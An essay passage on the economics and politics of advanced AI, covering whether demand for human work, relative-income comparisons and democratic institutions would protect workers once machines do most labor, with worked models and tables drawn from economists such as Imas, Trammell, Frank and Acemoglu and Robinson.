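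Imas therefore relies more on what people buy as they get richer. He cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes explain more than 75 percent of the historical shift of spending and employment between sectors, such as the move from farming to manufacturing and then to services. Changes in relative prices explain only about a quarter. Spending by rich households fits this pattern. In 2022, the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for education, entertainment and eating out.

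He also argues that the desire for exclusive things is hard to satisfy because it depends on what other people lack. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some randomly chosen participants could not have it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, participants bid on art prints. They valued human-made art 44 percent more when a print was the only copy instead of one of many, but AI-made art only 21 percent more, apparently because AI-made work feels reproducible even when only one copy exists.

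The experiment with art prints supports part of this argument, but the difference was modest. If human-made and AI-made prints were worth the same when there were many copies, a unique human-made print would sell for about 19 percent more than a unique AI-made one. Automation could easily create a much larger gap in cost. We also can't infer much about nurses from a preference for human artists. Patients now pay for a nurse's skill and company together, and nobody knows how much they would pay for the company alone if a machine gave better care.

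### Could a mild preference for people be enough?

Surprisingly, a weak preference for human work could in theory be enough to keep labor's share of income high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives an example in which a person's well-being is:

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods a person consumes, and L is the quantity of human work she consumes. People can live very well without human work, because it adds at most 1 point to the 10 that machines can provide. But K can grow without limit, while there is never more than one worker per person.

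With L held at 1, prices reflect how much people value one more unit of each. The share of all spending that goes to human work is 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and almost 99 percent when K is 10. People who already have plenty of everything machines can make would give up much of it for one concert.

Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to fall toward zero, partly because many other things will also stay scarce. His list includes natural beaches, historical artifacts, uncongested roads and flight paths, patented products, and inventions that nobody can mass-produce yet. Some goods stay valuable because people use them to compete. If one side in a lawsuit or a war doubles its spending, the other may have to follow, so even a huge supply of machine-made weapons or legal advice might not satisfy demand.

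The work that customers most clearly value because a human does it is still a small part of spending. The arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of US GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent. By comparison, mining makes up 1.2 percent. Imas's figure of 50 million workers contrasts with these small shares because most of those workers do jobs that machines can't yet do well. Their present wages therefore don't measure how much customers would pay just to have a human do the work.

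Time is another obstacle for human performers, because the audience could spend the evening on something else. If people enjoy an hour of machine-made entertainment more than an hour with a human performer, the performer may be unable to fill the hall even with free tickets. Trammell compares this to self-driving taxis, where a rich passenger who prefers to ride without a driver won't choose a human driver just because the ride is free. This argument is weaker for friendship, childcare or sport, where the other person may be the reason for spending the time. Audiences already spend more on watching people play chess than on watching computers, although the computers play better.

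Trammell's most important objection is that new goods keep appearing. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend almost all the rest of their income on singers. People today spend almost nothing on singers by comparison, because cars, smartphones and many other goods have been invented since. Advanced AI could speed up such inventions. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell argues that what rich people buy today is therefore a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are equally rich, because they will have different things to choose from.

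A study by Joachim Hubmer that both economists cite supports this objection. Hubmer finds that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. Yet as the country got richer, labor's share of income fell, because technology created more uses for capital. Imas accepts this and claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy, even if its share is lower than today.

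Restrepo doubts that the human touch will remain irreplaceable. His result that labor's share vanishes assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of it. He asks whether parents would really keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't human. If they would choose the AI, the cost of computing power limits what human doctors and therapists can charge, as it does for other workers in his model. Imas is right in the long run only if some people want human company so much that no machine-made alternative could ever replace it at the margin.

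### Who would pay for human company?

Workers cannot keep up their income just by hiring one another. They also buy food, electricity and other things from the owners of machines, and they have to earn that money back by selling something to the owners. If machines produce everything else and all spending on human work goes to workers, then:

labor's share of income = o ÷ (1 − w + o)

Here w is the fraction of their income that workers spend on each other's work, and o is the fraction that owners spend on it. If w is 30 percent, owners need to spend about 4.5 percent of their income on human work to give labor the 6 percent share in the running example. If they spend 10 percent, labor's share is 12.5 percent, and with output up 20-fold the average wage buys about four times as many reproducible goods as before. But to keep labor's share at 60 percent, owners would have to spend 105 percent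 of their income on human work, which is impossible. Even if workers spent 60 percent of their income on each other's work, owners would have to spend 60 percent of theirs to keep labor's share there.

Even a little demand from owners for what workers sell could greatly raise workers' purchasing power without restoring labor's share of income. If owners wanted nothing from workers, labor income would fall to zero unless workers stopped buying from owners.

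Imas had earlier worried that total demand could collapse if workers lose their income and owners already have everything they want. He now thinks this is less likely because the desire for status will keep the rich looking for things that others can't have. Trammell replies that the rich can also compete for status by investing. A billionaire can gain status from a rocket company or from ranking among the world's richest people, and neither requires many workers once machines can build the rockets. People who compete this way spend less of their wealth, so over time they will own a growing share of the world's wealth. Owners' spending on human work could then fall as a fraction of income even if most people still loved live music.

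Even strong demand for human work might support few jobs. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) expect customers to pay high premiums for work they can verify as human, but doubt that this market could absorb everyone who loses an office job. They expect most of the value to go to the owners of AI infrastructure. A famous singer can perform for millions of people but a carer can look after only a few, so most jobs in a large relational sector would have to be in care, teaching and similar work. Women, migrants and people on low incomes do much of the care work today, and McGurk and Khachaturov warn that these workers may not receive the premium even if customers pay it.

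They also point to scarcity created by law. Where it requires a licensed person to take responsibility for a medical or legal decision, that person remains necessary even if AI does most of the work. How long this lasts depends on lawmakers as well as customers.

A relational economy could also make workers more dependent on individual customers. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier compares it to the court of Louis XIV, where nobles gained land and lucrative positions through personal connections and spent much of their time on gossip and intrigue. The comparison fits a private tutor who lives on the fees of one rich family better than a therapist with 30 clients, who would keep most of her income if one left. If thousands of other people could do the tutor's job, she has little bargaining power, however much the family prefers a human tutor.

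## Does being richer make up for ranking lower?

The worker in the running example may be less satisfied after her wage doubles, even if higher rents don't use up the gain, because people judge what they have partly by what others have.

### Scarce goods and goods that confer rank

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch separated the material economy, where output per worker can keep rising, from a positional economy of goods, jobs and social relationships. Donald Hirsch's *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on* quotes his definition of these as either "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or getting worse as more people use them. Fred Hirsch's chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* argues that no amount of growth can satisfy desires for distinction, exclusive access or leadership. As these desires become more important, extra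 output does less for people.

Hirsch's category includes both goods that are useful in themselves and goods that people value for the rank they confer. A quiet beach is pleasant even for someone who doesn't know who else has one, while a gold medal is worth having only because other people didn't win it.

Many goods are useful in themselves and also give people an advantage over others. A university degree, for example, teaches skills and sets graduates apart. Third Bit's *Keeping Up With Everybody* describes how participation in higher education in wealthy countries rose from about 5 percent to 50 percent. The skills were still useful, but a degree alone no longer distinguished anyone, so students began to compete for places at prestigious universities and for postgraduate degrees.

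The economist Robert Frank argues in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004) that such competition wastes resources. One of his examples is job candidates who buy expensive suits to impress an interviewer. If ten equally qualified candidates each spend an extra $1,000, together they have spent $10,000, and each still has a one in ten chance of getting the job. But any candidate who alone stopped spending would risk lowering their own chance. Frank calls the harm that each buyer does to the others a **positional externality**.

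This can hurt people who feel no envy. American houses near better schools cost more, so a family that doesn't care how its house compares with others may still have to buy an average one to get its children into an average school. By Frank's figures, the median new American house grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to more than 2,300 in 2000, although the median family's real income scarcely changed. He attributes this to an "expenditure cascade." When the richest families build bigger houses, the families just below them start to think of a bigger house as normal, and so on down the income scale.

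Frank (2005) argues in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* that the losses arise because people care about relative consumption more in some areas of life than in others. In a random sample of Swedes, income and cars were highly positional while leisure and car safety were not, according to a study quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*. People may therefore work long hours to buy cars that no longer impress anyone once the neighbors have them too, and take less time off than they would all prefer.

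Cheaper production doesn't necessarily end such contests. Stevenson writes that washing machines and vacuum cleaners at first raised standards of housekeeping instead of freeing women's time. In 1965, American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers together do now. AI could similarly raise the standard for anything people use to impress each other, such as wedding speeches and college applications.

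In *Assume the Positional*, Kashdan and Klein (2006) accept that positional goods are scarce but think Frank exaggerates the waste from competing for them. They argue that various mechanisms already limit this waste, and that leisure and government activity may be more positional than he assumes. If people competed over holidays as much as over cars, they would have less reason to regret working to buy cars.

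### How much comparison would cancel the gain?

A simple model shows how strong these comparisons would have to be to outweigh a doubled wage:

satisfaction = log(own consumption) − γ × log(average consumption)

The parameter γ measures how much comparison matters. If γ is 0, people care only about their own consumption. If γ is 1, only the ratio of their consumption to the average matters, so growth that makes everyone richer in the same proportion leaves satisfaction unchanged.

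In the running example, own consumption doubles and average consumption rises 20-fold. The change in satisfaction is therefore:

log 2 − γ × log 20 = 0.69 − 3.00γ

This is negative, meaning workers are worse off, if γ is greater than about 0.23. The threshold would be somewhat higher if owners saved more. For example, if they used to spend all their income and now reinvest half, average consumption rises only about 10.6-fold and the threshold is 0.29.

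Whom people compare themselves with makes a much bigger difference:

| Whom the worker compares herself with | Rise in their consumption | She is worse off if γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Other workers | 2 times | 1 |
| Mostly other workers (four fifths of the weight), partly everyone | 3.2 times | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 20 times | 0.23 |
| Owners of capital | 47 times | 0.18 |

Frank gives some reason to expect workers to compare themselves with other workers rather than with owners. He writes that the comparisons people care about are highly local, and quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that beggars envy other beggars who earn more, not millionaires. But the expenditure cascade he describes could connect workers to owners indirectly, through the many people who have both a salary and some shares.

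### How strong are the comparisons people make?

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that the country as a whole does not seem to become happier as it grows richer. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. Frank cites Japan, where income per person rose many-fold between 1960 and the late 1980s while reported happiness stayed about the same. In *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, Clark, Frijters and Shields found no obvious rise in life satisfaction over about 30 years in five countries whose incomes had risen sharply, except in Italy, the poorest of them.

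The model explains the paradox if γ is close to 1. Two people in the same country face the same average, so the richer one is more satisfied whatever γ is. But when everyone's consumption grows in the same proportion, each person's satisfaction rises only 1 − γ times as much as it would if they alone got richer.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 that the paradox came from too little data. With surveys from many more countries, they found that well-being rises with the logarithm of income at about the same rate between countries as within them. In the model, this means γ is close to 0. They also pointed out that repeated changes to the Japanese survey's questions had hidden a rise in satisfaction. In her chapter on life after AGI, Stevenson finds a correlation of roughly 0.8 between average life satisfaction and the logarithm of GDP per person, and no clear income at which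 satisfaction stops rising. In the 25 largest countries, a given percentage gain in income goes with a similar gain in well-being. Easterlin has continued to defend the paradox, arguing that the link disappears over periods of ten years or more.

These studies measure income but not how people compare themselves with others. Someone in Denmark has a higher income than someone in Bolivia and also has richer neighbors, whose taxes pay for better hospitals and schools. If those benefits offset the discomfort of having richer neighbors, γ would appear to be 0 when it isn't.

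The economist Erzo Luttmer (2005) tried to measure comparison directly by matching Americans' reported well-being to incomes in their local area, which had about 150,000 residents on average. People with the same income were less happy where their neighbors earned more. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham, 2016) describes this negative effect as equal in size to the positive effect of people's own income, which corresponds to a γ of about 1. Luttmer accounted for local house prices, so he attributed the result to comparison rather than the cost of living.

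Ifcher and colleagues repeated the exercise with Gallup surveys and found that the answer depends on the size of the area. Having richer neighbors was associated with higher well-being within a ZIP code of about 7,500 people, but with lower well-being within a metropolitan area of about 850,000. After they accounted for public services and living costs, the relationship disappeared or became positive. Richer neighbors seem to improve nearby schools and parks, while a richer region raises living costs. For low-income people in low-income ZIP codes, though, having richer neighbors within the ZIP code was associated with lower well-being.

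If the harm comes through rents, it already reduces what the wage can buy, so counting it again as a loss of status would exaggerate what workers lose. The benefits would also depend on where the owners of AI live and what taxes they pay, and workers would gain nothing from the owners' private schools or gated parks.

Other results vary just as much. Geeta Kingdon and John Knight found that South Africans were happier when others in their small local cluster earned more, and that this effect was larger than that of their own income. They think people in these communities may care about each other's welfare. But Abel Brodeur and Sarah Flèche found that people in Somerville, Massachusetts, were less satisfied when others on their street or block had higher incomes, perhaps because they could see what those neighbors bought.

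Other people's success can also be encouraging. Albert Hirschman and Michael Rothschild compared this to a traffic jam in a tunnel, where drivers cheer up when the next lane starts to move because they expect to move soon too. Claudia Senik found evidence of this effect in the United States and in the formerly communist countries of Europe. The effect would be weak in the running example, because a worker who sees shareholders getting richer has no reason to expect her wages to catch up. Hirschman and Rothschild also thought it would not last long if people's hopes were not met.

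The answer also depends on how researchers measure well-being. Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone compared how strongly income predicts well-being for individuals and for whole areas. When Americans evaluated their lives overall, the link with income was at most about 20 percent weaker for areas than for individuals, which means a γ of no more than 0.2 in the model. But when people reported how happy they had felt the day before, residents of richer states were no happier than those of poorer ones, which suggests a γ of about 1. A worker who became richer but ranked lower might therefore rate her life as better but enjoy her days less.

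Sara Solnick and David Hemenway instead asked people to choose between imaginary societies. They surveyed 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health, Harvard Magazine reports. One question asked whether respondents would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Forty-eight percent preferred the smaller income and the higher rank. In the model, a person makes that choice only if γ is greater than a third.

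Such answers are easy to misread. Frank asks readers to choose between earning $110,000 while others earn $200,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $85,000. Preferring the second requires a γ of only 0.11, which is too low to cancel the gain in the running example. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that answers to these surveys depend on how researchers set up the questions and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show more interest in real income than in relative income. Many nurses move to richer countries, even though they may well go from the middle of one income distribution to near the bottom of another. But they may still compare themselves with people at home, so their choice doesn't prove that rank is unimportant to them.

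The estimates lead to very different conclusions about the running example. Each percentage below is the change in a worker's own consumption that would affect her satisfaction as much as the changes in the example do, if nobody else's consumption changed.

| Evidence | Implied γ | If she compares herself with everyone | If she compares herself with other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Wolfers | about 0 | +100% | +100% |
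| Deaton and Stone, overall life evaluation | up to 0.2 | +10% | +74% |
| Solnick and Hemenway, middle respondent | about 0.33 | −26% | +59% |
| Luttmer; Deaton and Stone, happiness yesterday | about 1 | −90% | 0% |

So the evidence doesn't show whether γ is above or below 0.23. But unless γ is close to 1, workers who mainly compare themselves with each other gain a lot when their wages double.

### Does the size of the gap matter, or only the order?

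The most convincing evidence that comparison affects people comes from an experiment at the University of California. In 2008, a newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees online. For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed a random selection of staff at three campuses about the website, then surveyed employees a few days later. About 19 percent of those who weren't sent the email had used the site, compared with almost 50 percent of those who were. Most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

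Among the 6,411 people in the main analysis, the email made those paid below the median for their department and type of job less satisfied, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also made them 4.3 percentage points more likely to say they would very probably look for a new job, an increase of a fifth. The email did not make those paid above the median more satisfied. Only some recipients looked at the website because of the email, so the effect on them could be up to 3.6 times as large.

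Nobody's pay had changed, so the experiment isolates the effect of comparison, which studies of income cannot do. It also counts against the idea that people see their colleagues' high pay as a sign of raises to come, since that should have pleased the lower-paid. But the survey measured job satisfaction, not satisfaction with life. An employee who learns that her university pays a colleague more may feel cheated, but might not feel that way about a stranger's dividends.

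Card and colleagues found that a person's pay rank in her department mattered more than the gap between her pay and her colleagues'. Third Bit reports a similar finding by Christopher Boyce and colleagues, who used a long-running survey of British households. Income level no longer had a statistically significant effect on life satisfaction once they included income rank.

If rank is what matters, the model overstates the loss in the running example. A worker who was already poorer than the owners of capital does not drop in rank when those owners get richer, and people who live only on wages keep the same ranking relative to one another.

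But many people have both wages and investments, and their income ranking could change a lot. Suppose Ana earns $70,000 and owns no shares, while her colleague Ben earns $60,000 and gets $4,000 in dividends, so Ana has the higher income. After the change in the running example, Ana's wage is $140,000, while Ben has a wage of $120,000 and dividends of $188,000, for a total of $308,000. A small inheritance would then matter more than a promotion for how people rank among their colleagues and neighbors, whose incomes are the hardest to ignore.

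### Satisfaction with life and a sense of meaning

Money may make people more satisfied with their lives without making those lives feel more meaningful. Stevenson compares how people in 132 countries answered when asked whether their lives have an important purpose or meaning. People in poor countries were more likely to say yes, even though they were much less satisfied with their lives. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that the difference in meaning disappears once they account for religion, so higher income probably doesn't reduce meaning by itself. A country's income also has little connection with whether its people feel proud of something they did the day before or have done something interesting.

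A Japanese government survey asked people how much *ikigai* (what makes life worth living) they had. People with higher incomes reported somewhat more, but income was much more weakly linked to *ikigai* than to life satisfaction. People with little *ikigai* were much less likely to volunteer or take part in their community, which may be partly because people who find life worthwhile are more inclined to join in.

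These results suggest that a doubled wage would not make up for lost purpose, but they don't show that losing a job means losing purpose. Stevenson cites research in which lower-income workers felt a greater sense of purpose after retiring. Highly skilled workers tend to find more meaning in their jobs, so they may have more to lose from AI than people who worked mainly for the money.

Stevenson's history of housework is less reassuring. As appliances took over much of this work, many American women felt that their constant activity no longer had a compelling purpose. The writer Betty Friedan urged them to build new identities through education, civic life, creative work and, for many, a paid job. Women's labor force participation rose from under a third to 60 percent by the end of the century. If AI does most paid work, it will be much harder to build an identity through a job, and more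 people will have to find purpose in family, friendship, faith or voluntary work. Some of these are already declining. The average American spent 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020, and most of that fall came before the pandemic.

### Can everyone be near the top of something?

Falling in the income ranking would matter less if people could gain rank in other ways. In *Polycentric status contests* (2026), the economist Vlad Tarko argues that markets tend to split the most harmful contests into competing hierarchies. When a high position in one becomes very expensive, others have a reason to offer alternatives, such as a new club, prize or league. Tarko also expects markets to eliminate some positional goods and to turn damaging status contests into more useful prestige contests. Governments, by contrast, often prop up a single hierarchy.

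An essay from the Cato Institute gives the example of a champion high-school quarterback in a Texas town that loves football. Peyton Manning is a better quarterback and makes millions more, but the two are never in the same room, so the boy feels like a star.

More people can rank near the top of something when there are more hierarchies. In a town of 1,000 people with one hierarchy, 100 people are in the top tenth. If the town has ten unrelated hierarchies and everyone takes part in all of them, about 650 people are in the top tenth of at least one. For this to help, people also have to care more about the hierarchies they rank high in than the ones they rank low in, which they seem fairly good at.

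But if money decides the order in all ten, the same 100 people rank highest in each. A chess club is fairly safe from this because wealth buys coaching but not talent, while sailing, art collecting and philanthropy are vulnerable. Paid work also creates many hierarchies, and a respected electrician or senior nurse loses her standing in one of them if nobody needs her skill. AI would leave people more time to build new hierarchies, but they would have to persuade others to take these seriously.

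New hierarchies also help little when rank decides who gets something useful. Winning a baking contest does not get a father's children into a good school if the family cannot afford to live near it, and it gives him no power over his landlord or the government. Tarko's argument is therefore more convincing for the feeling of being looked down on than for the tangible disadvantages that Frank describes.

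### Extrapolating from today's incomes

A doubled wage is well within the range that researchers have studied, but a 20-fold rise in average consumption that mostly bypasses workers is far outside it. In the United States, the average household income is about 1.4 times the median, while in the running example, output per worker is almost 17 times the average wage. Luttmer and Ifcher and colleagues compared places with much smaller differences in income, and γ may not stay the same across such a large gap. People might stop comparing themselves with owners who live so differently, or they might resent them more than people resent richer neighbors today.

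The relationship found in the surveys also cannot hold for very large income gains. Suppose each doubling of income adds half a point on a ten-point scale. An owner who starts at 7.5 and whose income rises 47-fold would then reach about 10.3, which is impossible. Either satisfaction rises more slowly at very high incomes, or people begin to use the scale differently.

People's reference groups could also change even if their incomes didn't. In 2001, Norwegian tax records became easy to search online, so people could look up what their neighbors and colleagues earned. Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the gap in well-being between richer and poorer Norwegians widened by 29 percent, as Third Bit reports. If workers in an AI economy saw the owners' lives on their screens every day, they might compare themselves with everyone rather than only with other workers. If the owners lived out of sight,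 workers might feel better about their position, though they would still pay the same rents.

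## Why would governments and firms heed people whose work they do not need?

Workers who don't mind ranking below the owners of capital still need those owners, and the government, to leave them what they have. Both now have selfish reasons to do so, because firms need staff, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who carry out orders. If AI can do the work, generate the revenue and carry out the orders, people will need another way to influence governments and firms.

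The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have studied when powerful people make concessions to people who have no formal power. They start by asking why elites created most democracies, even though democracy takes power away from elites.

### Why elites grant the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century European elites extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution. In their model, a rich elite holds power at first, and the poor are a majority who can seize the economy. Revolution destroys part of the economy, and the poor share what is left. Suppose total income is Y, there are N poor people with an income of y each, and a fraction μ of the economy survives. The poor gain from a revolution if:

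μY ÷ N > y

Multiplying both sides by N and dividing by Y turns the right side into Ny ÷ Y, the poor's share of income. The poor therefore gain from revolution when the fraction of the economy that survives it exceeds that share. In the running example, workers start with 60 percent of income, so they gain only if more than 60 percent of the economy survives. Once their share falls to 6 percent, they would gain even if revolution destroyed 90 percent of the economy. The doubled wage doesn't remove the motive to revolt, because what they could seize has grown 20-fold.

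But a motive isn't enough. In the model, μ is zero in most years, perhaps because the poor are too disorganized to gain anything from a revolt. When a war or a slump gives them an opening, the elite has to respond.

Suppose a country has 80 poor people who earn $50,000 a year and 20 rich people who earn $300,000. In a year when revolution is a threat, a revolution would leave half of the economy intact and give each poor person $62,500 a year from then on. The elite could instead tax everyone at 40 percent and share the money equally, which would raise a poor person's income to $70,000. (In the model, a higher tax would drive people into untaxed work.) For that year, the poor would be better off with the transfer than with a revolution.

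But by the next year the danger has passed, so the elite has no reason to pay, and the poor are back at $50,000 with no way to revolt. The elite can promise to continue the payments, but the poor know the elite will gain by breaking that promise as soon as it safely can. This is the **commitment problem**, in which people who keep all the power cannot make a believable promise about how they will use it later. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem because they are the majority and can then set the tax themselves every year.

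The table shows what each option is worth to a poor person as a steady yearly income, assuming that people value next year's income 5 percent less than this year's.

| Option in a dangerous year | Value to a poor person |
|---|---|
| No concession, no revolt | $50,000 |
| Transfers in dangerous years only, which come one year in 50 | $51,400 |
| Revolution | $62,500 |
| Transfers in dangerous years only, which come four years in five | $66,200 |
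| The vote | $70,000 |

If threats of revolution are rare, the elite can prevent one only by giving the poor the vote. They would rather keep power, but they accept democracy because it leaves them $220,000 each, while a revolution would leave them nothing. If threats are frequent, the poor can count on being paid again soon, so the elite can prevent a revolution with payments and keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with its strong socialist party, got a welfare state before real democracy. The boundary between the two outcomes is more complicated than in the original paper, and Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction. When threats are neither rare nor constant, the poor may take the money now because they expect to win the vote in the next crisis.

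Elites can also use force. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson write that elites concede democracy when repression is too costly and nobody believes their promises. They explain coups the same way. A majority that fears a coup can offer the rich lower taxes, but the rich have just as much reason to doubt that the offer will last. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) adds that people are more likely to revolt when they have little to lose, as in a recession. AI could make revolt more or less likely. People without jobs lose no wages by protesting, but people who live on government payments could lose all their income if the government can cut off individual protesters.

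Not everyone thinks fear explains why elites share their privileges. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) proposes that elites extend secure property rights to others to encourage investment. That motive would also weaken if elites had machines that could produce everything they want. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves accept that changing values and rivalry within the elite contributed to democratization, especially to votes for women. The more values mattered, the less we should expect democracy to depend on people's usefulness.

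### An illustration: the most that elites would concede

A simple inequality shows how AI could change what people can extract from an elite, meaning here the people who own most capital and control the government:

concessions ≤ L + πW

An elite that cares only about its own wealth won't concede more than it expects to lose by refusing. That expected loss depends on what the elite loses if people withhold their work, taxes and service (L), the wealth at stake in a revolt (W), and the chance that a revolt succeeds (π).

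AI lowers L, because machines can replace the people who walk out. It raises W, because the owners have much more to lose. It may also lower π, if governments can use AI to watch the population and no longer need human soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. In the table, W comes from the running example and is measured as the owners' yearly income per worker. The values of L and π are invented.

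| Per worker, per year | Before AI | After, same π | After, lower π | After, tiny π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | $30,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| π | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| W | $40,000 | $1,880,000 | $1,880,000 | $1,880,000 |
| Most the elite would concede | $32,000 | $99,000 | $42,600 | $6,880 |
| As a share of owners' income | 80% | 5.3% | 2.3% | 0.4% |

If a revolt is as likely to succeed as before, people could extract three times as much in transfers. Even if its chance of success falls from 5 percent to 2 percent, they could extract a third more than before. Transfers could therefore grow in absolute terms while people lose control over them.

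Before AI, $30,000 of the $32,000 comes from things people can withhold on any ordinary day. After AI, with π at 2 percent, only $5,000 of the $42,600 does. The rest depends on how a violent confrontation would go, which people can't easily test and which the elite can work to change. The value of each percentage point of π rises from $400 to $18,800 per worker, which gives the elite 47 times as much reason to invest in surveillance. If that investment succeeded, it would eliminate much of what the elite had been willing to pay.

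The inequality puts an upper limit on what people could get, but it doesn't predict what they would get. It also leaves out elections, habit and kindness, which are the subject of much of the disagreement about AI.

### Can democracy outlast the value of labor?

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) applies Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to automation and concludes that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries. He argues partly from the historical record. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years, and democracy has been common for only about 200. Other trends of that length have reversed, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece.

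He also argues that industrialization gave elites less to fear from voters. Voters could break up a landed aristocrat's estate and farm the pieces, but a car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also benefited from some of what voters wanted, such as public schools that trained their workers. Refusing reform became more dangerous, because workers lived close together in cities, armies relied on mass conscription, and a strike in one place could stop production in many others.

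Garfinkel expects full automation to undo most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and machines could suppress protests. The elite would also have more to fear from voters, because most people might live on welfare, the rich could no longer say they had earned their money through work, and redistribution would disrupt production less. He describes the present as a period between industrialization and automation that happens to favor democracy.

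Garfinkel put the chance that a much smaller fraction of people will live in democracies in a thousand years at about four in five, but warned readers not to take the number too seriously. The historical part of his argument is weak unless we know how often 200-year trends reverse, and we can't learn that from a few examples. The economic part depends on a theory that he thinks explains only some of the historical cases. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) also worries that the conditions behind modern democracy may not last, and sees democratic decline already under way.

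Trammell and Patel disagree with Garfinkel. They expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now limit taxes partly because people who keep little of what they earn may work less or start fewer companies. That reason disappears when machines do the work. Voters also tend to see inherited capital as a less fair source of inequality than wages, so they may be more willing to tax it. Trammell and Patel think democratic control can survive even if labor loses its economic importance, because political power can also rest on people's capacity to disrupt a society that ignores them.

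Governments and firms probably wouldn't heed people whose work they do not need without a deliberate effort to make that happen. Physical fitness used to be a byproduct of work, but when people moved to desk jobs, they had to start going to the gym. Similarly, if employment no longer produced widely shared power as a byproduct, society would have to maintain that power deliberately.

Retirees offer some evidence that votes can protect people whose labor nobody needs. They do little paid work, and a strike by them would disrupt little production, yet politicians in rich democracies are careful not to offend them. But retirees live among workers who expect to retire one day and who have their own leverage. Nobody has yet seen how well votes protect people when almost no voters' labor is needed.

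Acemoglu and Robinson's account of coups suggests why that could matter. A 10 percent tax on the owners' income in the running example would cost them $188,000 per worker each year. If they could abolish elections, and if revolts had a 2 percent chance of success, they would have to concede at most $42,600 per worker, saving at least $145,400 minus the cost of the coup. Before AI, the same tax would have cost them $4,000 per worker, far less than the $32,000 that people without a vote might have forced them to give up. Automation therefore makes generous redistribution easier to finance, but it also gives the owners a much larger reason to end it.

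Coups today need cooperation from thousands of people, and many have failed because soldiers or officials refused. If machines replace those people, the risk of a coup depends heavily on whom the machines obey. If a president can order an AI army to surround the parliament, constitutional government loses the unwritten protection that soldiers might refuse.

Competition between states also limits what voters could win. Trammell and Patel stress that capital would be more mobile than it is today, because a robot factory doesn't need a skilled local workforce. If capital earns 5 percent a year and investors make all their new investments in a low-tax country, that country will have twice as much capital as its high-tax neighbor in around a decade. If capital earns 100 percent, it takes a year. The country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and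 then nobody could pressure it to raise its taxes. Trammell and Patel have some hope, which they call tenuous, that AI will help governments monitor agreements and punish cheating.

Mobile capital also complicates Garfinkel's argument. Owners who can easily move their wealth abroad have less to fear from voters, and so less reason to attack democracy. People might then keep their elections but gain little from them.

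### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, think governments would neglect people even without a coup. They argue that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring them taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. Governments build schools because educated workers pay more tax. Technology companies have done their engineers' laundry because the engineers could leave for a competitor. As people become better off, they gain bargaining power and use it to demand more.

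An AI system that does the work breaks this loop. Drago and Laine compare it to oil, which can make a government rich without requiring it to invest in its citizens. In 2022, corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. If taxes on AI companies came to dominate, a finance minister would have more reason to listen to a handful of companies than to millions of households. Some oil-rich countries, such as Norway, do invest in their citizens, but Drago and Laine think these exceptions depend on strong institutions that were in place before the money arrived.

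Drago and Laine's argument also applies to jobs that people would prefer humans to do. Parents may well want human teachers, but in their view, the government that pays the teachers would have lost its financial reason to fund schools. If so, the demand for human company that Imas describes would protect employment less in public services than in private ones.

It is less clear how far firms would neglect people, because firms also need customers. In the running example, workers can buy twice as many reproducible goods as before, so a supermarket still has good reason to serve them, whatever others spend on rockets. But a boycott by all workers, which would once have cost businesses up to 60 percent of their sales, would now cost them up to 6 percent. Workers would be well served as long as companies compete for their money, but they would have little influence over company decisions that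 don't involve selling to them, such as where to build a power plant or which laws to lobby for.

Companies would still answer to shareholders. One commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues expected AI-run companies to still pass most of their surplus to the people who own them. That would help people in proportion to their shares, and most people have few or none.

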